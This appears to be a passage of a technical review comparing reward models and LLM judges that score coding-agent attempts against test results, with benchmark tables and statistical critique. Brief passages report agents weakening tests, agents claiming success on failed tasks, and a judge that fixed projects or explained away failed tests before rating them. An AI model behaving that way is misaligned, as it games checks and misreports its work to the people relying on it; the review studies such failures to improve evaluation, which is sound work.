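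SWE-RM also had an advantage unrelated to its design, because its training data included trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which produced two of the three test sets. The older reward models were trained on trajectories from older agents. On OpenHands-LM-32B, where SWE-RM had no such advantage, its lead over the SWE-Gym model was 7.2 points instead of 10.8, and its lead over the DeepSWE model was 4.2 instead of 8.8. These leads are still large, and they are the better estimate of what the additional data and longer context achieved, though a later comparison on newer agents is less favorable to SWE-RM.

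### More data, and from which agents

Training on more trajectories improved both SWE-RM's selection among attempts and its calibration. With fewer than about 5,000 trajectories, selection sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew, as one would expect from a model that makes occasional extreme errors. With more than 20,000, selection generally improved with more attempts. Increasing the number of trajectories from 25,000 to 100,000 improved selection only slightly more, but it continued to move the scores of successes and failures further apart. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 trajectories to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

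The SWE-Gym reward model was trained on 2,636 trajectories, a dataset size at which additional attempts can make results worse. In its original evaluation, however, additional attempts improved results. This may be because most of its successful training examples came from the same agent whose attempts it was choosing among. A dataset this small could be enough for a familiar agent but not an unfamiliar one.

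Pan and colleagues also varied the source of the trajectories. With a reward model trained only on GPT-4o and Claude trajectories, the success rate leveled off at around 22%, barely better than a single attempt. Training on a mixture of those trajectories and the agent's own raised the success rate to 27% when the reward model chose from eight attempts. In the same experiments, fine-tuning all of the reward model's parameters gave a success rate of 27.2%, compared with 29.8% for training only a small set of added parameters, possibly because this made it harder for the model to memorize the few examples.

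With much more data, the benefit of mixing agents was smaller. Shum and colleagues trained one reward model on attempts by the agent under test, one on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and one on both. The model trained on both had the highest AUC for both Qwen3-Coder agents, Flash and Max, by about 0.02. With Flash, the attempts it selected succeeded 59.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 58.2% for the two single-source models. With Max, its success rate was the lowest of the three, at 70.2% compared with 71.0% and 70.6%. None of these gaps exceeds seven tasks, so the selection results don't show that any of the three models is better.

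The choice of task collection mattered a little more. With Flash, a reward model trained on SWE-rebench alone reached a best-of-32 result of 61.2%, compared with 58.4% for one trained on SWE-smith alone. Adding SWE-smith and SWE-Gym to SWE-rebench did not change the result. Pooled AUC was a poor guide to selection, even within one research team's experiments on one set of tasks. The SWE-rebench model had an AUC of 0.814, well above the final SWE-RM's 0.783, but SWE-RM selected slightly better.

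### The ratio of successes to failures

Shum and colleagues also held the amount of training data fixed and changed the proportion of successes.

| Successes to failures in training | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
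| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

They adopted the 2:1 ratio of successes to failures. It has the best AUC for both agents, but across ratios AUC differs by less than 0.03 and selection by less than 2.5 points, with no steady trend. Only calibration changes a lot, probably because the share of successes in the training data changes. A reward model trained on eight failures for every success learns that about 11% of attempts succeed. The two agents succeed about 52% and 67% of the time, so its scores are far too low. At 2:1, 67% of the training examples are successes, which happens to match Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate.

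If so, retraining isn't the only remedy. When the proportion of successes is all that differs between training and use, a standard correction multiplies the odds that the score implies by

(odds of success in use) / (odds of success in training).

For a model trained at 1:8 and used on an agent that succeeds two times out of three, or at odds of 2 to 1, the multiplier is 2 ÷ (1/8), or 16. A score of 0.2 is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a corrected score of 0.8. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but it requires an estimate of the agent's success rate, which a developer can get by running the agent on a sample of tasks with tests.

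In the main comparison, SWE-RM's calibration errors of 0.047 to 0.080 are much lower than those of the SWE-Gym model, which was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures and on trajectories from much weaker agents. Some of that gap probably reflects the difference in success rates, and a one-number correction could have removed that part.

### SWE-Critix and the always-pass baseline

Hu and Chong trained SWE-Critix, the reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict. In October 2026, they tested it on far more tasks than SWE-bench Verified contains. They took their data from CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 trajectories covering 51,000 issues in 1,655 repositories, and set aside a random 20% of the issues, with all their trajectories, for testing.

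Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared pairs of attempts at the same issue, one successful and one failed, and explained in writing what decided each outcome. Fine-tuning on 10,390 trajectories with these explanations taught the base model, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, to reason in the same way. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model judged about ten times as many trajectories, which came without explanations. It received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the test result and −1 when its verdict didn't match or it gave no readable verdict.

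Overall accuracy was 57% for the untrained model, 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. Of the 43,445 test trajectories, 28,741 were successes, so labeling every trajectory a success would have been 66% accurate.

| Source of tasks | Trajectories | Always-pass baseline | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Failures recognized by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
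| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 68% | 60% | 52% | 62% | 52% |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 65% | 56% | 71% | 78% | 77% |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 66% | 56% | 66% | 82% | 61% |
| All | 43,445 | 66% | 57% | 66% | 78% | 64% |

The final model gained 12 points over that baseline, not 21. On the R2E-Gym tasks it was about five points less accurate than an evaluator that doesn't read the trajectories. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym supplied too little training data. The overall figure depends heavily on SWE-smith, whose synthetic bugs account for 59% of the test trajectories and produced the largest improvement.

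The untrained model's 57% accuracy mostly reflects problems with its formatting. It recognized 51 of the 14,704 failures and called nearly everything else a success. It scored below the always-pass baseline only because many of its answers contained no readable verdict, and these count as errors. Hu and Chong report that 9.6% of answers had this problem, but their published counts imply 14.5% of trajectories. Among answers with a readable verdict, accuracy was 66.2%, matching the baseline to one decimal place.

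The fine-tuned model's accuracy of 66% was about what an evaluator would score by accepting everything, but the model had learned to tell failures from successes. It recognized 62% of the failures and 67% of the successes, which gave it a Youden index of 0.30, compared with zero for accepting everything. Because two thirds of the attempts were successes, wrongly rejecting many of them lowered accuracy as much as catching failures raised it. After reinforcement learning the index rose to 0.49, mainly because the model accepted 85% of successes. Even on R2E-Gym, where the final model's accuracy was below the baseline, its index was 0.19, so its verdicts carried some information.

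The final model still accepted 36% of the failures. A developer who kept only the attempts it accepted would reduce the share of failures from 34% to 18%, which is useful but not enough to justify merging code unread. With a weaker agent that succeeded on 30% of its attempts, about half of the accepted attempts would be failures if the model accepted successes and failures at the same rates.

These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the test data are narrow in some ways. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, produced every trajectory for both training and testing. Because the data are split by issue, the same repository can appear in both sets, and SWE-Critix may have benefited from knowing the projects. The SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym studies ruled out this advantage by using separate repositories. Hu and Chong also removed trajectories over 64,000 tokens and those without a patch, which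 together made up 16% of the collection. Removing attempts without a patch probably made the test harder, since those failures are easy to spot. Removing the long trajectories leaves accuracy unknown on long jobs, which developers would least like to check by hand.

SWE-Critix and SWE-RM have not been compared directly. Hu and Chong plan to add other reward models as baselines, but so far they report results only for the three stages of their own model. They also evaluate only yes-or-no verdicts, which can't be used to choose among several accepted attempts.

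### Dockerless, which sees the correct patch

Zeng and colleagues compared several reward models on the same attempts. Their test set contains 500 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Each part has equal numbers of successes and failures. The trajectories come from several language models, half of them in OpenHands and half in SWE-agent.

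| Reward model | AUC, SWE-bench Verified | AUC, Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| R2E-Gym | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| DeepSWE | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |

Dockerless's lead of 14.3 points over the DeepSWE model is not a fair measure of its method, because Dockerless receives the human-written reference patch and the three older models don't. The study didn't test Dockerless without the patch, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from it. The patch may account for much of the lead, since GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 0.759 on SWE-bench Verified with the patch in its prompt and no special training. The repository search that distinguishes Dockerless from simpler evaluators contributed much less, as Dockerless still had an AUC of 0.783 without any questions to investigate.

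One attempt shows how the search can help. An agent fixed a color setting in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, with a one-line condition, while the human fix added a helper variable. The agent's patch passed the tests, but the DeepSWE reward model gave it 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the change reached the code for both axes and preserved the existing options, and gave it 0.996.

The older models' scores are also much lower than in the SWE-RM study. The SWE-Gym reward model has an AUC of 0.610 here, compared with AUCs of 0.718 to 0.776 in that study, although both used attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Shum and colleagues scored one agent at a time, always in OpenHands, while this test set mixes language models and scaffolds. That makes it risky to compare AUCs between papers, even when the benchmark is the same. On Multi-SWE-bench Flash, the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym models, both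 trained only on Python projects, perform close to chance.

Zeng and colleagues then trained the same agent three times, each with a different source of reward. The agent started at 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified and ended at 62.4% with rewards from tests, 62.0% with Dockerless and 60.6% with the DeepSWE reward model. The ordering agrees with the AUCs, but the highest and lowest scores differ by nine tasks out of 500. The agent trained on test results also worked in full environments with each project's dependencies installed, while the other two did not, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

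Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, trained a reward model on pairs of trajectories and used it to choose an agent's next action, which raised the agent's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. They don't report how often the reward model's scores agree with test results, and agent results like these can't substitute for checking the scores directly.

### When the labels are wrong

Every figure in these comparisons measures agreement with tests, and tests make mistakes. The effect on measured accuracy depends on whether the reward model makes the same mistakes. Suppose the tests mislabel a fraction e of attempts, and a reward model is right about a fraction a of them. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reward model agrees with the tests on

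a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

of the attempts. With a at 90% and e at 10%, the measured accuracy is 82%, so the study understates how good the reward model is. Some of the failures that SWE-Critix "wrongly" accepted may be correct patches that an overly strict test rejected.

At the other extreme, a reward model that reproduced every verdict of the same tests would have a measured accuracy of 100% but be right 90% of the time. Training pushes reward models toward reproducing test verdicts, because the training labels come from the same kind of tests as the evaluation labels. The model never sees the hidden tests, but it can learn which kinds of patches tend to pass them. If the tests in a collection usually check only the input from the bug report, patches that handle only that input will usually pass, and the model will learn to accept them.

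Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors. They removed tasks that no attempt had solved, which they say often had unfair tests or vague descriptions, and they expect a large, varied dataset to average out the remaining errors. Averaging works for random errors, such as those from what Han and colleagues call flaky tests, which can pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the tests share. Removing unsolved tasks can catch tests that reject correct patches, but not tests that accept incorrect ones. Shum and colleagues also describe the labels as coming from the fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the reported bug but broke something else could enter the training data as a success.

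Errors in test labels distort comparisons between reward models less than they distort absolute accuracy figures, but only if those errors are unrelated to the models' own. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 10 points in accuracy is measured as 8, and the better model still ranks higher. If a model shares the tests' errors, the ranking can reverse, because a model that has learned to accept bugs the tests miss will outscore one that rejects patches with those bugs.

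## General-purpose LLM judges compared with test results

An LLM judge isn't trained on the test results that researchers check it against, so unlike a reward model, it can't learn the blind spots of one test suite. Its accuracy depends on the language model, the prompt's contents, and how software converts the answer into a score. Several 2026 studies varied one of these factors at a time.

### A simple judge of command-line work

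*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used a pointwise judge and published its prompt. The prompt contains the task and a log of the agent's messages, commands and their output, without the agent's private reasoning. If the log is too long, software cuts out the middle, leaving a quarter of the space for the beginning and three quarters for the end. The instructions tell the judge to rely only on evidence in the log, to check the agent's claims of success against it, and to consider every requirement. The judge writes an analysis of up to 300 words and then a number from 0.00 to 1.00. The software submits the attempt with the highest number and breaks ties at random.

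Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 32 attempts at each task, and three models judged the same attempts. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and an easier benchmark, OpenThoughts-TBLite. The judges were Qwen3.5-9B itself; Tmax-9B, a version of it trained for terminal work; and GLM-5.2, an open model about 80 times larger.

| Judge | Best of 32, TBLite | Best of 32, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share of possible gain, TBLite | Share of possible gain, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
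|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Perfect pick | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |

With the same prompt, the larger model, GLM-5.2, captured far more of the possible gain than the small judges. On its own attempts, it captured 74% on TBLite, compared with 31% and 32% for the small judges, and 52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 44% and 47%. It also did better on attempts by the other two models, though the margin varied a lot.

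GLM-5.2 solves 72.8% of TBLite and 62.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a single attempt, which is more than it achieves by picking from 32 attempts by the small model. A developer who can run GLM-5.2 is therefore usually better off giving it the task than using it as a judge, even if it judges well.

### Reading the probabilities behind a rating

The probability-weighted ratings that removed the ties on the database task are part of a larger method by Kwok and colleagues. Their prompt contains two attempts at the same task and asks for a rating of each on a 20-level scale. The score for trajectory τ on task x is

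R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g),

where C is the number of criteria, K the number of times the judge repeats each rating, and G the number of score levels. The term p(v_g | x, c, τ) is the probability the judge gives to level v_g under criterion c, and φ(v_g) is that level's numerical value. Suppose that on a five-point scale one attempt gets a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, while another gets a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. An ordinary judge rates both 5. The formula gives them 4.9 and 4.6.

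Kwok and colleagues varied G, K and C on pairs of successful and failed attempts from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Score levels, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated ratings, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from one to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

G = 1 presumably means reading only the most likely rating, since a one-level scale couldn't rank anything. The three criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain signs of failure. The gains overlap, so together they don't make the judge 10 points better.

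The benefit of reading probabilities also depends heavily on the rule for ties. Kwok and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the successful attempt scores strictly higher, so ordinary ratings get no credit for the 27% of comparisons they tie. Under this rule, averages of 16 ordinary ratings were about 74.7% accurate. Half credit for their few remaining ties would raise that to about 77.5%, matching the probability-based score with 16 repeats.

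Their figures for GPT-5.5 show the same pattern. Its interface doesn't provide probabilities, so they passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities instead. This raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's own ratings tied in 10.9% of comparisons, and giving half credit for ties would raise their accuracy to 80.4%. Overall, the probability-based scores seem to be no more accurate than whole-number ratings with ties broken by a coin toss, though they can do better in particular cases, as they did on the database task. The gains from repeated ratings and separate criteria are more reliable, because they come from comparisons between probability-based scores, which had no ties.

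Kwok and colleagues run a tournament to choose among more than two attempts. Judges can favor whichever attempt comes first in the prompt, so the software arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbors, placing each attempt first once and second once. It then compares the leaders with all the others. With 20 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, comparing every pair raised the success rate from 52.6% to 67.4%. A tournament with three leaders reached 66.2% with about a third as many comparisons.

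The gains were smaller with stronger agents. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt at every task in SWE-bench Verified, and the judge's picks succeeded 78.2% of the time. Random picks would have succeeded 76.1% of the time and perfect picks 84.4%, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so the judge's picks solved seven more of the 500 tasks than always submitting its patch. On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts by GPT-5.5, selection raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect picks would have reached 92.1%. The judge achieved 38% of the possible gain, but this amounted to only three of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

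### Checklists written from the repository

The judges described so far decide for themselves what a good attempt should contain. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, separate that decision from the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository as it was before the fix, with no access to the hidden tests or the reference patch, and writes a checklist of about 20 items. They cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and likely behavior when the code runs. Each item i has a weight w_i of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the checklist and the patch, and gives each item a mark s_i of 1 or 0. The patch's score is

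S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

A patch that meets the items weighted 3 and 1 but misses the one weighted 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. GPT-5 receives only the final patch, because Raghavendra and colleagues wanted to keep the agent's reasoning from influencing the grade.

They compared this method with four others on SWE-bench Verified, with 16 attempts per task from each of two agents.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
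|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 judging from the issue and patch alone | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect pick | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist captured 63% of the possible gain with one agent and 56% with the other. GPT-5 without a checklist captured 50% and 41%. The method in the second row uses no judge. Software submits the patch whose text most resembles the rest, and this captured 37% and 31%. Some of the gain that appears to come from a judge can therefore be achieved without one, with little computation.

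The choice of model to write the checklist matters much more than the choice of grader. When Qwen3-Coder-30B or Qwen3-32B wrote the checklists for the Qwen3-Coder-30B attempts, selection reached only about 45% and 43%, less than the text comparison. Changing the grader from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort raised the result from 52.6% to 55.0%, each with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Access to the repository also helped. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote checklists from the issue alone, selection fell by 4.0 points with Qwen3-32B, to slightly below GPT-5 with no checklist, and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-Coder-30B.

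For one parser bug, an item in the checklist written from the issue tested whether the patch changed the code that handles relational operators. The corresponding item in the checklist written from the repository required a `visit_Compare` method in the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. The second item is much easier to grade consistently, but it would penalize a correct fix that was implemented differently. Human-written reference patches, which pass every test, scored 0.82 on average, losing marks mainly on items about where and how much to edit.

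Checklist scores agreed fairly well with test results. Their AUC on the Qwen3-32B attempts was 0.886, and passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing ones often scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The AUC pools all tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

Some disagreements arise because the tests pass flawed patches. In one Matplotlib task, saving a figure crashed because the library called a function without a renderer, the object that does the drawing. An agent's patch stopped the crash by returning a zero-size box when the renderer was missing. The patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the checklist. To estimate how common such cases are, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the checklist's objections to patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections as substantive and attributed the rest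 to faults in the checklist, such as redundant or overly specific items. The 54% is a rough figure because GPT-5 had also graded the patches.

As with GLM-5.2, the expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be more useful as the agent than as the judge. It is a much stronger programmer than either Qwen model, so a developer who can afford to have it study the repository could ask it to fix the bug. The results are more relevant to training, where the goal is to improve the weaker model.

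### Reading the code without running it

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) have the judge decide whether two patches would produce the same test results. The judge can search and read files in the repository for up to 100 steps, but it can't run the project's code or tests.

The judge was tested with two prompts. With the first, it gives a verdict with free-form reasoning. With the second, it must fill in a template before reaching a conclusion, stating what each patch changes, tracing what each relevant test would do with each patch, and giving a counterexample if the outcomes differ.

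A Django bug involving two-digit years shows how the template can help. One patch called `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and kept the last two digits, while the other calculated them with arithmetic. With free-form reasoning, the judge treated `format` as Python's built-in function and rated the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that this Django file has its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number.

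The headline result comes from 200 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, which the judge compared with the reference patches.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the issue and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the modified files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the repository, free-form reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
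| Exploring the repository, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Exploring the repository made no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy until the template specified what to look for. The template roughly doubled the number of steps. A simple measure of text similarity was 73% accurate, but Ugare and Chandra chose its threshold on the same 200 patches, which inflates that figure.

The 93% figure depends on the judge having the reference patch and the tests that decide the outcome, which nobody has for an open bug. For the SymPy bug in `kernS`, those tests show that the function must turn one particular string into `2*x/(x-1)`. The judge would only need to trace that call through the new code, compare the code with the working fix, and check that the older tests still pass. Without the tests and the fix, it must first work out what correct behavior is, which is often the hard part of reviewing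 a patch.

Ugare and Chandra acknowledge the dependence on tests and announce an extension to cases without them, but the main text of their paper gives no results for it. Even the simplest method in the table includes the reference patch. For bugs that nobody has fixed yet, the results of Raghavendra and colleagues are a better guide, since their judges had neither tests nor a reference patch. The 93% result is still useful for training on old bugs that have tests but no working environment to run them in.

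Accuracy was lower on 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra selected to be difficult, many of which looked alike but had different test results. The template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on these pairs from 78.2% to 88.8%. With the template, the model correctly judged 93.0% of the equivalent pairs and 82.9% of the others, so it was more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one.

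### Judges that write and run their own tests

Reading the code may not be enough to judge larger jobs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, tested judges on NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 tasks in which an agent builds an entire software project from a written description. Several models produced up to four versions of each project, and the original project's test suite scored each version. The judge turned the description into a checklist, examined the project and gave an overall rating.

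An early judge often read the code without running anything and passed projects that looked plausible but didn't work. The Qwen Team then changed the prompt to require tests, but the judge checked individual functions and gave good ratings to projects that couldn't start. In other runs, it fixed a project's bugs before rating the project, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests. Each revision of the prompt addressed one of these problems.

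The judge picked the best version of a project 57.9% of the time with the first tested revision of its prompt and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth revision with even more rules lowered this to 59.6%. These differences may be mostly noise, because the fourth prompt scored only 62.6% in a separate comparison of judge models, with what appears to be the same model. The average loss from picking the wrong version didn't improve, at 0.086 with the first revision and 0.089 with the fourth. The Qwen Team doesn't report accuracy for the judge that only read code, so the benefit of running the code is unmeasured.

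The choice of judge model had a clearer effect. The Qwen Team reports Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that counts a correctly ordered pair as +1, a wrongly ordered pair as −1 and a tie as 0. Pairwise accuracy with half credit for ties is therefore (1 + τ) / 2.

| Judge model | Picked the best version | Pairwise accuracy | Average loss in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 79% | 0.052 |
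| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 78% | 0.054 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 75% | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 71% | 0.087 |

The accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 points between runs, so a single run could easily have ranked it first or third.

For websites, the Qwen Team compared a checklist judge with human preferences, since tests can't assess visual design. The judge received screenshots and source code for 671 tasks, each completed by eight models. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 or 0.905, depending on the judge model. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, and the judge model with the better overall ranking had the lower agreement. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can produce a good ranking even when the judge is unreliable on individual tasks. Agreement below 50% suggests that ties count as a separate outcome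 or as disagreements, but the Qwen Team doesn't explain how it treated them.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In one Terminal-Bench task from Suvarna and colleagues, only one of 32 attempts succeeded, but Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of them successful. Its pick was no better than random, while GLM-5.2 picked the attempt that worked. Hu and Chong's untrained model was also lenient, recognizing almost none of the failures in their test set.

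Running tests doesn't fully prevent lenient ratings. The projects that Claude Opus 4.7 rated 8 or higher on the NL2Repo scale, meaning good enough overall, had an average test score of only 0.615. Confident claims by the agent are one likely cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell real successes in customer-service tasks from failures that the agent had reported as successes. None had an AUC above 0.65, even with the full task specification in the prompt.

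Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite problem. They took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no. These are the shares of correct solutions that the models rejected on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks:

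| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Asking the models for an explanation alone had mixed effects. On all three benchmarks, asking for a fix as well made every model reject more correct code than it did with the simplest prompt. Most of the models already accepted few buggy solutions, so there was little to gain. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on HumanEval fell from 2.4% to zero, but its Youden index fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

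Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% cited requirements that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ugare and Chandra, whose judge became more accurate when it had to justify its verdicts. The order of the answer may explain the difference. Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to affect it, whereas Ugare and Chandra's template puts the evidence before the conclusion and the terminal judge's prompt puts the analysis before the score. A request to explain and repair faults may also suggest to the model that there are faults to find. Jin and Chen's study is therefore a good reason to avoid asking for a verdict and then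 a fix, but weak evidence against asking a judge to reason.

Their rates probably don't apply to coding agents. The solutions are single functions, the models are mostly older, and most of the buggy versions contain one deliberately inserted error. Some of the "correct" code may also deserve rejection, because many task descriptions are only a sentence long and can be read in more than one way.

A judge's leniency or strictness matters most when a developer has only one patch to evaluate, since a judge that is equally lenient toward every attempt can still pick the best of several. The developer can run the judge on attempts with known test results and use the results to set a threshold for accepting patches. This may need repeating after a change of agent, since a judge's error rates can differ between agents, as Li found in a comparison of 35 agents.

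## Whether training on chat preferences carries over to coding agents

Companies and universities have released dozens of reward models trained on people's preferences between chat answers. A team that wants to rank coding attempts could download one instead of collecting thousands of trajectories and running tests on them. People often warn that such models do poorly on multi-step work with tools.

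The warning is that a reward model trained on chat preferences ranks coding trajectories less accurately than a similar model trained on such trajectories, and that the cause is the chat training rather than the model's size, its context length or the difficulty of the task. A chat-trained model's low accuracy alone supports neither claim, because specialized models and expensive LLM judges may do just as badly on the same trajectories.

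Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would run a leading chat reward model, unchanged, on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench trajectories and compare its scores with the benchmark's test results. The nearest evidence comes from single code responses, single tool calls, and whole tool-using trajectories outside programming.

### Developers' choices between two pieces of code

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* introduces TRACE, a method for comparing evaluators with developers and identifying what each group values. The data include about 500 comparisons for each of three kinds of work. In completion, a code editor offered two ways to fill a gap in the code and the developer accepted one. In editing, the developer selected some code, described a change and chose between two results. In chat, a user asked for code and voted for one of two answers.

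The 13 evaluators were seven general-purpose language models, four models fine-tuned as judges, and two small reward models, PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B. Because order can sway an LLM judge, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders. Position-consistent accuracy measures how often the judge agreed with the developer, excluding pairs where its choice changed with the order. Chance accuracy is 50%. The best results were 68.1% on completion, 56.1% on edits and 67.4% on chat, each from a different model.

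Position-consistent accuracy can overstate the quality of a judge that is rarely consistent. On chat, Atla Selene 1 Mini had a position-consistent accuracy of 63.8% but a plain accuracy of 19.0%. The plain figures make sense only if inconsistent choices count as errors, so the judge was consistent on about 30% of pairs (19.0 / 63.8).

Under that rule, a judge that tossed a coin every time would have a plain accuracy of 25%, because it would be consistent on half the pairs and right on half of those. A reward model that scored at random would get 50%, because the order of the responses doesn't affect its scores. Giving judges half credit for inconsistent pairs puts everyone on the same scale:

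half-credit accuracy = plain accuracy + ½ · (1 − plain accuracy / position-consistent accuracy).

| Evaluator | Completion, plain | Edits, plain | Chat, plain | Completion, half credit | Edits, half credit | Chat, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% | 38.8% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 52.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 60.1% | 52.9% | 63.7% |
| Skywork Critic (70B) | 48.6% | 32.0% | 51.6% | 60.2% | 53.5% | 59.9% |
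| Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | 46.4% | 31.8% | 27.8% | 59.0% | 51.1% | 57.0% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| PairRM | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

By plain accuracy, a reward model scores highest on both completion and edits. With half credit, the two reward models score lowest of the 13 evaluators on edits and chat, though no evaluator scores far above chance on edits.

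GRM-Gemma-2B's 60.8% on completion is probably too high. The model was right on 54.6% of the pairs that fit into its context and on 100% of the truncated ones. These percentages imply 68 truncated pairs, and a model that barely beats chance with the full text is very unlikely to get all of them right. The developer's choice was always the second response in the completion data, because the researchers kept only those cases. If truncation removed the difference between the two responses, a tie-breaking rule that favors the second response could have produced the 100%. So neither reward model clearly beat chance on any of the three tasks. But both are small, at 0.4 and 2 billion parameters, which makes them weak examples of chat reward models.

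The study also compared the majority vote of human annotators with the developer's choice on 30 pairs per task. The two matched 83.3% of the time on completion, 66.7% on edits and 70.0% on chat, which is 15, 11 and 3 points above the best position-consistent accuracy. With so few pairs, the true rate for edits could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Still, some of the evaluators' errors probably reflect individual taste that other programmers can't predict either.

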